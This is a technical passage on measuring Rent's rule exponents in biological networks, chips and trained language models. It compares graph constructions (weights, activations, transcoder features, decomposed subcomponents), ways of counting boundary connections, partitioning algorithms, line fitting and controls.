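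Of the systems in these studies, HMAX has the architecture closest to that of a trained network, but Partzsch and Schüffny drew its connections at random and did not train it. Its Rent exponent of 0.916 therefore reflects only its layers and local wiring. HMAX can serve as a model for an untrained control, but this result does not show what learning would add.

For the worm, they found an exponent of 0.827. Bassett and colleagues had found 0.77 for the same 277 neurons, using a different partitioning algorithm and dropping points more than 5% away from the fitted line. The curve also flattened at about 30 neurons, so a single exponent describes the worm only roughly. They suggested that the worm's nervous system may be too small for wiring to constrain it much.

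In a later paper, *Network-driven design principles for neuromorphic systems*, Partzsch and Schüffny (2015) instead counted the distinct outside neurons that send signals into a block. A neuron sends the same signal to many others, so a block needs only one incoming line from an outside neuron, even if 20 neurons in the block receive its signal. In a random network of 10,000 neurons with a 1% chance of any connection, this count at first rises in proportion to block size. It levels off once blocks reach about 100 neurons, because most of the network already sends signals into a block of that size. A locally wired network of the same density has about the same count for the smallest blocks, but as blocks grow it soon needs less than a tenth as many inputs.

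With this way of counting, the curve flattens even for a random network. A straight line fitted across the bend would have a low slope, although the network has no modules.

### Modules defined by function

All of these studies defined their blocks with an algorithm or with boxes in space. How and Navlakha (2018), in *Evidence of Rentian Scaling of Functional Modules in Diverse Biological Networks*, instead used groups that biologists already knew to have a function. Their main networks were maps of which proteins bind to each other in six species. They took these groups from the Gene Ontology, a database that records which proteins take part in each biological process. Most of these records come from laboratory work, such as disabling a gene and seeing what fails, and do not depend on the shape of the network.

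Each process became one point on the plot, with the number of its proteins on one axis and the number of links to proteins outside it on the other. The processes shared many proteins. On average, a protein belonged to 12.5 processes in fission yeast and 35.8 in mice, whereas the blocks of a chip share no gates.

The table shows the exponents at the paper's main setting, with R² in brackets. R² measures how closely the points follow the line, and 1 is a perfect fit. The last column shows the results of repeating the functional analysis with high-confidence binding data from a second database, STRING.

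| Species | Interactions | Functional modules | Graph cuts | Functional modules, STRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 7,068 | 0.591 (0.80) | 0.744 (0.77) | 0.631 (0.85) |
| Fission yeast | 6,943 | 0.625 (0.79) | 0.844 (0.85) | 0.758 (0.92) |
| Fly | 18,952 | 0.755 (0.95) | 0.882 (0.77) | 0.762 (0.87) |
| Plant | 15,606 | 0.771 (0.88) | 0.753 (0.83) | 0.851 (0.73) |
| Baker's yeast | 65,810 | 0.781 (0.87) | 0.964 (0.61) | 0.728 (0.81) |
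| Human | 102,884 | 0.860 (0.88) | 1.039 (0.25) | 0.641 (0.32) |

Functional modules gave better fits than hMetis in every species except fission yeast. The contrast is largest in the human network, where graph cuts gave an R² of 0.25, which is hardly a power law. How and Navlakha write that graph cuts always gave the higher exponent, but the plant is an exception in their table. Although hMetis is designed to cut few links, it may produce steeper lines because it reduces the number of cut links proportionally more for small blocks than for large ones, which lowers the small-block end of the line.

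Their controls are harder to interpret. They shuffled the proteins among modules, rewired the links, or did both, and repeated each procedure 100 times. The real exponent was significantly lower in every case, but with 100 repeats, even a tiny gap will be statistically significant. The gaps were small. Shuffling the proteins raised the mouse exponent from 0.591 to 0.607 and the fly's from 0.755 to 0.764.

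How and Navlakha also fixed each control's coefficient at the real network's value, because changes in the coefficient otherwise masked the change in slope. With the coefficient fixed, any control with more external links at all module sizes must get a steeper slope. The gaps in slope therefore partly reflect the number of external links, and only partly how that number scales with module size. For a module of 500 proteins, the mouse's gap amounts to about 10% more external links. In all six species, the shuffled modules also followed a power law more closely than the real ones did, so a good straight-line fit is not evidence that a module is natural.

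The choice of modules changed the results more than the controls did. When How and Navlakha used every process in the database, including those that largely repeat one another, the mouse exponent rose from 0.591 to 0.809, while the human exponent rose only from 0.860 to 0.887, and the plant became the highest of the six species. Changing the source of the links also had a large effect. With links from STRING, the human exponent fell to 0.641 and the fit was poor. Comparing species by their exponents is therefore risky.

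They also analysed the worm, sorting 239 of its neurons into eight groups by function, such as smell, touch and movement. The exponent was 0.859, and the controls ranged from 0.920 to 0.960. The gap is much clearer than the one Bassett and colleagues found with graph cuts, although it comes from a line fitted to only eight points.

### Size, wiring and cost

Forecasting across model sizes requires knowing whether the exponent changes as a network grows. In the protein networks, it rose with the number of links (R = 0.80). How and Navlakha suggested that larger networks add links between modules faster than links within them. But the data covered only six species, and a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The correlation disappeared in the STRING data (R = −0.05).

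The relationship was reversed in gene regulation. How and Navlakha studied 41 human and 25 mouse cell types, linking two genes if one controls the activity of the other. The exponents ranged from 0.795 to 0.937, and cell types with more links tended to have lower exponents (R = −0.64 in mice and −0.26 in humans). Embryonic stem cells had more links and lower exponents than mature mouse cells. These results don't support a general rule about how the exponent changes with size.

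In the regulatory networks, the exponent also hardly depends on which genes are linked. The mouse exponents changed by no more than 0.001 when the links were rewired so that each gene kept the same number of them. In such a dense network, with around 500 genes and 15,000 links, the module sizes and the number of links per gene seem to determine the exponent almost completely, and many artificial networks are even denser.

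Three networks from outside biology did not follow the rule. One linked products that Amazon customers bought together, another linked scientists who had co-written papers, and the third linked friends on YouTube. Their modules were product categories, publication venues and user groups, respectively. For Amazon, R² was only 0.11. How and Navlakha had restricted these networks to the 5,000 modules that scored best on measures of how separate they were. This selection favours modules with few external links at any size, which may have weakened the relation between size and external links.

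How and Navlakha offered two explanations for the difference. One is that Rent's rule is particular to networks that process information. The London Underground counts against this because its present map follows the rule, although its 1900 map did not. The other is that long wires, railway tracks and contacts between distant proteins require a lot of resources, whereas buying two unrelated products together requires almost no extra resources. They thought the scaling might be a by-product of such constraints rather than something evolution selected for.

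Ordinary training doesn't penalize weights for connecting distant neurons, so it lacks the pressure for short connections that keeps exponents down in brains and chips. If training produces low exponents, the cause must be something else, such as the structure of the task.

How and Navlakha showed with a simulation that a protein network can develop a realistic exponent without direct pressure on the exponent. In their model, a new protein begins as a copy of an existing one, often from the same module, and then loses some of its links, most likely those to proteins with which it shares few modules. After they tuned its three parameters, the model gave an exponent of 0.590 for the mouse, compared with the real 0.591. An older copying model that ignored modules gave 0.751. The new model was less accurate for fission yeast, giving 0.723 compared with the real 0.625.

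### Newer maps of whole brains

The worm's network is too small for a precise exponent. Halving it eight times leaves about one neuron per block, and the fit has to exclude the largest and smallest blocks. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*, analysed a far larger network, the brain of an adult fruit fly. It has 2,613,129 connections and 127,978 neurons, which would allow about 17 halvings. The statistics they list include path lengths, hubs and small recurring patterns of connection, but not a Rent exponent.

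Some of Lin and colleagues' results suggest what a measurement of the brain's Rent exponent might find. Only 3% of neuron pairs have branches within 50 micrometres of each other, but those pairs account for 71% of all connections. Wiring this local should put the exponent below that of a random network. The brain also has many highly connected neurons that join distant parts. When Lin and colleagues removed neurons from most to least connected, the network held together until they reached neurons with about 50 connections, then split into the left and right hemispheres. They had removed many neurons by then, and concluded that the brain's connectedness does not depend on a small group of them. The boundary count of a block as large as a hemisphere is therefore unlikely to come from just a few hubs.

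The review *The fractal brain* reports that Rent's rule holds between the modules of the fly brain, with an exponent typical of a system optimised for tight packing, but treats the mammalian neocortex as an open question. The fly result agrees with *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, which found evidence that packing density was important in the evolution of the fly's brain. Both fly results fit the explanation that physical constraints produce Rent's rule, but neither is much evidence about networks that occupy no physical space.

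Betzel and colleagues give two examples of communities that an algorithm found in the fly's wiring. One consists of neurons that experts had already classified as a single type, and the other mixes several types that are all broadly related to taste. An algorithm can thus find groups that match known functions, but someone still has to check what each group does.

In *The multiscale self-similarity of the weighted human brain connectome*, Barjuan, Zheng and Serrano (2025) studied human brain networks using the strengths of the links, which Bassett and colleagues had reduced to present or absent. They found that the pattern of strengths looked similar at every scale in every person's brain. This supports the idea that brain wiring is self-similar, but it cannot replace a Rent exponent.

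Other researchers have applied Rent's rule to activity instead of wiring. Constantin, Poulsen and colleagues (2020), in *Altered brain-wide auditory networks in a zebrafish model of fragile X syndrome*, recorded brain activity in zebrafish larvae while playing sounds to them. Their nodes were about 130 groups of neurons that responded to sound, and they linked two groups if the correlation between their activity was above 0.85. They counted links across 5,000 random boxes, as Bassett and colleagues had done. *Percolation may explain efficiency, robustness, and economy of the brain* applies a similar method to individual neurons, dividing the brain into cubes.

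Networks of this kind depend on what the animal is doing. In the zebrafish, louder sounds produced more links between regions, so the same brain had a different graph at each volume. The 0.85 threshold was also a choice, and a lower one would have added links. An exponent measured this way describes a brain's response to one stimulus at one threshold, while one measured on synapses describes the wiring shared by all its responses.

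## Choosing the parts and connections to count

A trained network's weights are fixed, but its activations depend on the input. Before measuring a Rent exponent, an analyst has to decide whether to build the graph from weights, activations or both, what to treat as a part, and how to count what crosses a block's boundary. These decisions can move the exponent from 0 to 1 for the same network.

### Neurons joined by weights

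The simplest graph has a node for each neuron and a link for each weight. It requires no extra training, and the weights are known exactly. A standard layer has every possible link, so an analyst has to ignore weights below some threshold or count each link by its strength.

The drawback of counting neurons as the parts is that a single neuron often mixes several meanings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that attention heads, the units of a transformer that move information between tokens, often do too.

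The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more features to represent than neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons and uses each neuron for many features. This overlap does little harm to the network as long as few features are active at once, but it can distort a Rent measurement. Suppose one feature occupies 20 neurons and influences another that occupies 20 neurons in the next layer. The weight graph has up to 400 links for this one influence, and some of them cross a boundary unless all 40 neurons are in the same block. These neurons also help represent other features, which connect to different groups of neurons, so no division can keep every connected group together. The weight graph could therefore have an exponent close to 1 even if the features themselves divide cleanly into modules.

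The graph also depends on the basis, the set of axes used to describe a vector of activations. In many models, rotating the axes of the residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the outputs unchanged, so no single coordinate of the stream has special status. But a nonlinear function acts separately on each neuron in a transformer's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer made of ordinary neurons), so rotating those neurons' axes would change what the network computes.

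Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed how much the choice of units matters. They looked for small sets of units that could account for how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were MLP neurons than when they were coordinates of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. With a better way of estimating influence, about 200 neurons were enough, about as few as with learned features.

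MLP neurons may be better parts than their reputation suggests, at least when they are strongly active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as those of learned features, while its weaker activations mixed several meanings. Neurons were much worse than features at representing narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each one most. The feature responded to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

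### Neurons joined by shared activity

One can also link neurons whose activity is correlated, as in the zebrafish study. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to the values each neuron produces at each token of a text. The method needs only recorded activations and can reveal relationships that no single weight shows.

The resulting groups may be fairly stable. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar groups of co-active neurons for different kinds of text. But a group may have little effect on a given task. Silencing one group of 37 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, lowered the model's accuracy at classifying news articles only from 86.1% to 85.4%.

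Using correlations as connections is a problem for Rent's rule because a shared cause can link neurons that send nothing to each other. If one neuron drives 20 others, the wiring has 20 links, but the correlation graph can have those 20 plus another 190 among the driven neurons. A partitioning algorithm would then find a tight module that isn't in the wiring.

The grouping of neurons also depends on how similarity is defined. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, grouped neurons by how they respond to inputs and, separately, by how they affect outputs. The two sets of groups had little in common.

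### Features in an attribution graph

Attribution graphs deal with superposition by using features as the parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built them for models made by the AI company Anthropic. The method has five steps:

1. Train a transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLPs that has many more units but activates only a few at a time. These units are the features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of them.
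2. Run the model on one prompt and record the active features, typically on the order of a hundred per token.
3. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for this prompt, and add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. The adjusted model now gives exactly the original output.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each node on each later one, which is the source's activation multiplied by a weight.
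5. Remove the nodes and links that have little influence on the output.

Because step 3 holds everything else fixed, the effects arriving at a feature add up to its input. This suits a Rent measurement, since the total strength of the links into a block is then the outside influence on the block's features.

But part of the computation is missing from the graph. Without error nodes, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the model on only about half of the test prompts. A newer design, described in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), reached a replacement score of 0.617, which is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features. Nearly 40% still comes from error nodes. These have no incoming links, because the method does not explain what produced the error, so any connection that ran through one is lost and blocks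 look more self-contained than they are. Freezing the attention patterns has a similar effect, because the graph includes the information a head moved but not the features that made it attend to one token instead of another.

Pruning also largely determines the graph's size in advance. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps the 4,096 most influential features, then finds the smallest graph that retains 80% of the node influence and 95% of the link influence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps at most 7,500 features. If a small and a large model both reach such a limit, their graphs will be about the same size, however the models differ.

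The number of features before pruning is also a choice. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah described a dictionary (a learned set of features) with 13 million entries. It had features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but the model also contained information about individual coffee shops there. Olah estimated that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, most of them very rare.

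It's also unclear how many of the features come from the model and how many from the transcoder. In 13 public transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features matching a single neuron typically made up around half of the feature activity in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. About 30% of the features in a 32,000-feature transcoder had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random start, but only about 2% did when the transcoder had a million features. An exponent measured on one transcoder should therefore be checked on others.

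Each attribution graph also holds for only one prompt because its error terms are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains. The model applies the same weights at every token position, so a feature active at ten tokens appears as ten nodes. A prompt ten times as long gives a graph with roughly ten times as many nodes, although the model is no larger. The exponent of such a graph describes a calculation rather than the machine that performs it, as do the exponents Greenfield derived for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform.

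To describe the model itself, one can merge the copies of each feature and average the links over many prompts, or calculate the links from the transcoder's weights without any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried the second method and found interference caused by superposition. The directions of different features overlap slightly, so many pairs have a nonzero weight even if they are never active together. One correction strengthens the links between features that are often active at the same time, but *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the corrected weights can be very different from the original ones and depend on the dataset. Both averaging and this correction depend on the choice of text, so comparisons between models should use the same text.

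### Components found by parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents. Each responds to a single direction in its input and produces a single direction in its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Training pushes the subcomponents to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for each input. A subcomponent is unneeded if weakening it by a random amount leaves the output unchanged.

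That work covered only toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version also searches for the most damaging combination of changes to the unneeded subcomponents. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token position. A partitioning program could halve the full set of 10,000 about 13 times.

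These subcomponents suit a Rent measurement better than features do in some respects. They come from the model's weights, so they are the same for every prompt and token position. They also cover attention, where one subcomponent often spans several heads. Each has one input direction and one output direction, so the obvious boundary count for a single subcomponent is 2.

Reconstruction is still imperfect. Using only the subcomponents needed at each token raised the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search could also find changes to supposedly unneeded subcomponents that ruined the output.

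Bushnaq and colleagues again used attribution to link the parts. They caution that an attribution graph shows how strongly one part influenced another but not the function that relates them, so the graph alone is not enough to calculate the model's output.

One of their examples shows how much the graph depends on pruning. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Pruning that only had to preserve this prediction left six subcomponents, which raised the probability to 0.895. But when an adversarial search could switch the discarded subcomponents partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. Pruning designed to withstand such interference left 150 subcomponents, 25 times as many.

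For "The prince lost", the more robust method left 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them also appeared at the same positions in the princess graph. With this much overlap between similar prompts, merging many graphs into one looks feasible. Grouping the subcomponents into larger parts is harder, because the current method relies only on which ones the model needs at the same token position. It can miss subcomponents that work together at different positions, as those in the two halves of an attention head often do.

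### One layer with three exponents

The choice of what to count can matter even more than the choice of graph. Take a single MLP layer in a transformer whose residual stream has width d = 1,000, so that each token has a vector of 1,000 numbers. The layer has 4,000 hidden neurons. Each one takes in all 1,000 numbers and adds a multiple of its activation to each of them. The hidden neurons have no links to each other. Three ways of counting the boundary connections of a block of n hidden neurons all seem reasonable:

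- **Edges.** Every neuron has 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights, so the block has 2dn.
- **Distinct signals.** The block takes in the same 1,000 numbers however many neurons use them, and sends out n activations. This makes d + n.
- **Independent dimensions.** With n neurons, the block can respond to at most n independent directions in the residual stream and write to at most n. Neither number can exceed d, so the maximum is 2·min(n, d).

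| Neurons in block (n) | Edges | Distinct signals | Independent dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 1,010 | 20 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 1,100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 | 8,000,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Slope from 10 to 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Slope from 100 to 1,000 | 1 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Slope from 1,000 to 4,000 | 1 | 0.66 | 0 |

A straight line fitted to the four points has a slope of 1 for edges, about 0.25 for signals and about 0.82 for dimensions. These values are not evidence about learning, because the same layer would give them before training.

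A pin on a chip corresponds to a signal, because a wire that branches to many gates in another block still leaves through one pin. Greenfield represents such a wire as a hyperedge, a single link that joins more than two nodes, and counts it once when it crosses a boundary.

Partzsch and Schüffny found the same contrast between steep and flat counts in two designs for neuron-like chips. In one, each synapse can have its own input, so the number of possible inputs rises in proportion to the number of neurons, with a slope of 1. In the other, a crossbar, each input feeds a whole column of synapses, much as on the input side of an MLP layer. A single neuron then has access to the same inputs as the entire chip, so the slope is 0. With 100 neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, the first design can take 10,000 inputs and the crossbar only 100.

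The signal count has a low slope because neurons in the same layer share inputs. Two separate blocks of 100 neurons each have 2,200 signals in total, and merging them reduces this to 1,200 because their 1,000 shared inputs are counted only once. This helps someone studying the layer, who only has to understand each input once, but no connection has become internal, so the merged block depends on the rest of the network as much as before. Only blocks that span several layers can have internal connections.

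The number of signals counted also depends on the basis. Suppose the neurons in a block have nonzero weights to only 50 of the residual stream's 1,000 coordinates. Rotating the stream could spread those weights over all the coordinates and raise the count to 1,000 without changing what the model does. The number of independent dimensions would stay the same, so it is the safer count wherever a block connects to the residual stream.

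These figures are for one token. If the graph had a separate copy of each neuron for each of 100 tokens, 100 neurons would become 10,000 nodes and the 1,100 signals would become 110,000. The slope between the two sizes is exactly 1, because copies of an MLP at different positions never interact directly. A long prompt can therefore raise the exponent just by adding copies of the same neurons.

### The residual stream as a shared bus

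An engineer would call the residual stream a bus, a set of wires shared by many components. Replacing the bus with direct links gives a very dense graph. A 32-layer transformer has 64 attention and MLP blocks, and each can affect every later one, which makes 2,016 pairs even without dividing the blocks into smaller parts, though many of these pairs may exchange almost nothing.

Treating each coordinate as a hyperedge is closer to how the bus works, but if all components touch all 1,000 coordinates, every block has a boundary count of 1,000 and the exponent is 0. Dividing the model between layers also gives an exponent of 0, because 4 consecutive layers take in 1,000 numbers per token and pass on 1,000, and so do 40. At this scale, trained and untrained transformers of this kind all look like chains.

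A more informative count uses the directions through which blocks pass information. If a block adds to the stream along 30 directions, but later components outside the block respond to only ten of them, the block has ten outgoing connections. Multiplying the block's output weights by the input weights of those later components gives a matrix whose rank is this number. The same calculation in reverse gives the incoming connections. For paths through attention, the calculation must also include the weights that the head applies to the information it moves.

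Interference gives such a matrix many weak dimensions, so the count should depend on their strength. One formula for the effective number of dimensions is

(Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

where the σ are the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength along each independent direction. Ten equal values give 10, and one dominant value gives about 1. Unlike the plain counts in the table, this number can change during training, and it does not depend on the basis of the residual stream.

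### Counting strength and bits

One can also add up the strengths of the links instead of counting them. Raw weights are unsuitable for this because their scale is partly arbitrary. For a common type of neuron, doubling the incoming weights and the bias while halving the outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. If the incoming and outgoing weights each added up to 10 beforehand, the total strength would rise from 20 to 25.

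Dividing each link's strength by the total strength of all links into its target removes this problem. Every part then receives a total of 1, so a block's incoming count is its number of parts multiplied by the share of their influence that comes from outside the block. For example, a block of 100 features that get 30% of their influence from outside has a count of 30. If a block of 1,000 features gets 15% from outside, its count is 150, and the slope between the two blocks is 0.70.

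Greenfield extended Rent's rule to traffic in a similar way. On chips with many processor cores, the cores exchange packets of data over a shared network instead of having a wire for each connection. The rule becomes

B = b·N^p

where N is the number of cores in a region, B is the traffic crossing its boundary and b is the average traffic of one core. The earlier argument about merging blocks carries over, with traffic in place of wires.

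Greenfield keeps this bandwidth exponent separate from the ordinary one. The ordinary exponent is fixed once a chip is built, while the bandwidth exponent depends on the software the chip runs. The two are equal only under certain conditions, such as when long wires are as busy as short ones. In a trained network, the weights correspond to the wires and the prompts to the software, so a model can have one exponent for its weights and a range of exponents for its activity.

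A good fit is also not enough to establish a bandwidth exponent. Greenfield spread 250 randomly generated tasks over an 8 × 8 grid of cores and measured an exponent of 0.89. The plot gave some support for a power law, but the distances packets travelled did not follow the pattern predicted by Rent's rule.

For a feature, traffic can be measured in bits. If a feature is active on a fraction q of tokens, knowing whether it is active provides on average

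−q·log₂q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

bits per token. This is 1 bit for a feature that is active half the time and about 0.01 bits for one that is active once in 1,000 tokens. By this formula, knowing which subcomponents the 67-million-parameter model needs at a given position provides at most about 1,440 bits, or 0.14 bits per subcomponent.

Counting bits is less sensitive to the size of the dictionary than counting signals. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens carries 0.08 bits. If a larger dictionary replaces it with ten narrower features, each active on 0.1% of tokens, the signal count rises from 1 to 10, but the information rises only to 0.11 bits. The formula leaves out how strongly a feature is active, and including this would require deciding how finely to round the activations. It also ignores correlations between features, so adding up the bits for a whole boundary gives an upper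 limit.

### Which choice suits which purpose

**Finding out what training changed.** MLP neurons are the best parts for comparing a trained network with its untrained version, because the same neurons exist in both. A transcoder would need separate training for each version, which could itself create differences. The effective number of dimensions is the best count of connections, because training cannot change the number of edges and usually won't change the number of signals.

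For finding nested modules, subcomponents are preferable in models small enough to decompose, because they cover the whole network and do not depend on the prompt. For larger models, the best available parts are transcoder features, with copies of the same feature at different positions merged. In both cases, link strengths should be averaged over a large sample of text and scaled so that those into each part add up to 1. Using strengths avoids choosing a threshold. Repeating the measurement on several decompositions would show how much the result depends on the parts.

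To forecast how much effort interpretation will take, it makes sense to count each outside feature that noticeably affects a block, and each feature inside the block that affects something outside. Each feature counts once, however many links it has, because someone studying the block has to learn what it means only once. This is also the closest equivalent of counting pins. The count in bits is a useful check, because an exponent that changes a lot with dictionary size is a poor basis for a forecast.

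An ordinary attribution graph, with a separate node for each token position, is suitable for explaining one behaviour. Its Rent exponent describes the model's computation on one prompt, so it should be reported with the prompt's length, the pruning rule and the share of influence from error nodes.

A comparison with a published exponent should use the same count as the original study. Studies of chips count distinct signals, while Bassett and colleagues counted links in the brain networks they measured.

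## Partitioning, fitting and controls

Once the graph and the way of counting are settled, measuring a Rent exponent takes six steps:

1. Divide the network into blocks at many scales, from halves down to groups of a few parts.
2. At each scale, average the block size n and the boundary count T.
3. Plot log T against log n and find Region I, the range where the points lie on a straight line.
4. Fit a line to Region I. Its slope is p.
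5. Repeat all of this on control networks, with the same program and settings.
6. Report the difference between the exponents and its uncertainty.

The arithmetic is easy. Most of the trouble comes from the choice of partitioning program, the choice of range and the choice of controls.

### A worked fit

Suppose a program divides a network of 4,096 parts into 16 blocks of 256, then into 64 blocks of 64, then into 256 blocks of 16. The average boundary counts are 970, 368 and 139. The slope is

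p = log(970/139) / log(256/16) = 0.70

The slope is also 0.70 within each half of the range, so the three points lie on a straight line. Extending the line back to n = 1 gives a t of about 20.

Three points are very few for estimating p. If the average at n = 16 were 10% higher, p would fall to 0.67. If the block sizes spanned a thousandfold range, the same error at one end would change p by at most 0.014.

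Now suppose that randomly rewired copies of the network average 194, 605 and 1,887 boundary connections at the same three block sizes. Their exponent is 0.82, which is 0.12 higher than the real network's. Both fitted lines start from about 20 connections per part, but at 256 parts, a block in the real network has only about half as many boundary connections as a block in a rewired copy.

### Choosing the blocks

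Minimum-cut bisection, which repeatedly halves the network while cutting as few links as possible, is the usual method for estimating topological exponents. Finding the best cut would take far too long in a large network, so programs approximate it. Older programs start from a random division and move nodes across the border when this reduces the number of cut links. hMetis first merges closely linked nodes until the network is small, divides the small version, then undoes the merging in stages, adjusting the border each time.

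Partitioning programs such as hMetis make random choices, so the Rent exponent varies from run to run. *Evolution of semantic networks in biomedical texts* (Chai and Bassett, 2018) applied Rent's rule to networks linking words that appeared close together in the introductions of 32 scientific manuscripts. Because of this variation, Chai and Bassett ran hMetis 100 times on each draft.

Requiring equal halves can also force a program to cut through a natural group. Suppose a network of 1,000 nodes consists of groups of 300 and 700 with 10 links between them, while the best equal split cuts 20 links. Bisection has to choose the equal split. The ratio cut avoids this by dividing the number of cut links by the product of the two sizes, where a lower score is better. The uneven split scores 10/(300 × 700), or about 0.00005, and the even one scores 20/(500 × 500), or 0.00008. Cutting off a single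 node with four links scores 4/(1 × 999), or about 0.004, which is far worse than either.

The spectral method finds good ratio cuts with linear algebra. Let A be the matrix that records which nodes share a link, and let D be the diagonal matrix of each node's number of links. The eigenvector of D − A with the second smallest eigenvalue gives every node a number, and linked nodes tend to get similar numbers. The program sorts the nodes by these numbers, tries splitting the list at every point, and keeps the split with the lowest ratio. Hagen and Kahng (1992), in *New Spectral Methods for Ratio Cut Partitioning and Clustering*, showed that the second smallest eigenvalue gives a good approximation of the lowest possible ratio. Dividing this eigenvalue by the number of nodes gives a lower limit on the ratio, so an analyst can check how much a cut could still be improved.

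Hagen and colleagues compared these methods on the same networks. The table includes two meshes whose exponents are known from theory.

| Network | Nodes | Theory | Random halves | Minimum-cut bisection | Spectral bisection | Spectral ratio cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary1 (circuit) | 752 | unknown | 0.916 | 0.721 | 0.647 | 0.488 |
| Biomed (circuit) | 6,417 | unknown | 0.920 | 0.934 | 0.779 | 0.599 |
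| Square mesh | 2,000 | 0.500 | 0.970 | 0.698 | 0.514 | 0.524 |
| Cubic mesh | 1,000 | 0.667 | 0.953 | 0.699 | 0.620 | 0.660 |

The Rent exponent of the circuit Primary1 ranges from 0.49 to 0.92 depending only on the partitioning program. On Biomed, the bisection program did no better than splitting the circuit at random. hMetis is later and stronger than the program in this comparison, but a high exponent may still only mean that the program failed to find good cuts.

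Hagen and colleagues therefore defined the intrinsic Rent parameter as the lowest exponent that any sequence of divisions could give. This is the value to aim for when testing whether a network can be divided cleanly. On the meshes, the ratio cut gave an exponent within 0.03 of this minimum.

Measured values can also come out too low. Papadopoulos, Blinder and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding of biological distribution networks with differing environmental constraints*, got 0.437 for a square lattice by bisection, where theory gives 0.5. The lattice's outer edge is probably the reason. Blocks on the edge of a 64 × 64 grid have no neighbours on at least one side, and large blocks are more likely to be on the edge. Square blocks of 4, 16, 64 and 256 nodes have on average 7.75, 15, 28 and 48 boundary links, and the slope through these points is 0.44. The square mesh in the table avoided this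 problem because it had 180 external connections, exactly enough to replace the links missing along the edge of a 40 × 50 grid.

A trained network has edges of this kind at its first and last layers. Counting the network's inputs and outputs as boundary connections would keep blocks in those layers from looking more self-contained than they are.

### Box counting and known modules

Box counting defines blocks by distance. A box of size b is a set of nodes in which any two are at most b − 1 links apart. The program covers the network with as few boxes as it can find for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each value of b gives one point on the plot. Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues preferred this method, but acknowledged that it yields few points when paths are short, because a single box soon covers the whole network.

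Box counting is a poor choice for trained networks unless the graph is very sparse, because their paths are very short. In a fully connected layer, a neuron reaches every neuron in the next layer in one step and every other neuron in its own layer in two. A box of size 3 could therefore hold two entire adjacent layers, which leaves almost nothing to fit.

The other option is to use modules already known to have a function, as How and Navlakha did with proteins. This avoids the errors of a partitioning program, but the exponent then depends on the list of modules, and for most trained networks no such list exists. An analyst would need groups of features whose functions someone had confirmed by intervening on them, and enough groups of different sizes to fit the exponent.

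For a trained network, it makes sense to run both hMetis and the spectral ratio cut and treat the lower curve as the better estimate. The controls must be partitioned with the same programs, because a thorough search will find some small cuts even in a random network.

### Averaging and finding Region I

One round of splitting can leave blocks of very different sizes, which complicates the averages. Hagen and colleagues solved this by always splitting the largest remaining block and recording the average size and pin count after each split. They used geometric averages. Switching to arithmetic averages changed Biomed's exponent by about 0.05 at most, and usually by less than 0.03.

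This procedure produces many points, 162 of them for Primary1 with the ratio cut. But each point differs from the previous one by a single split, so they carry much less information than 162 separate measurements, and the regression's standard error will be too small. Even with one point per level, the points are not independent, because the larger blocks consist of the smaller ones.

It may also be unnecessary to divide the network all the way down to single nodes. On the square mesh, Hagen and colleagues got within 5% of the final exponent after 29 to 49 points, depending on the variant of the method, whereas a complete division would have given 2,000. Stopping early could save a lot of computing on a large model.

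Researchers have located Region I in several ways:

- Hagen and colleagues fitted a line to all the points, dropped the point with the largest blocks if any point was more than 10% off the line, and repeated this until every remaining point was close enough.
- Partzsch and Schüffny removed individual points more than 5% off the line, wherever they were on the plot.
- For physical exponents, Bassett and colleagues used a fixed cut-off and ignored boxes containing half the nodes or more.
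- Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues used randomised copies of the network. At each box size, they measured how much the logarithm of the boundary count varied among the copies, relative to its average. Region II began where this variation reached a threshold, either 0.1 or 0.075.

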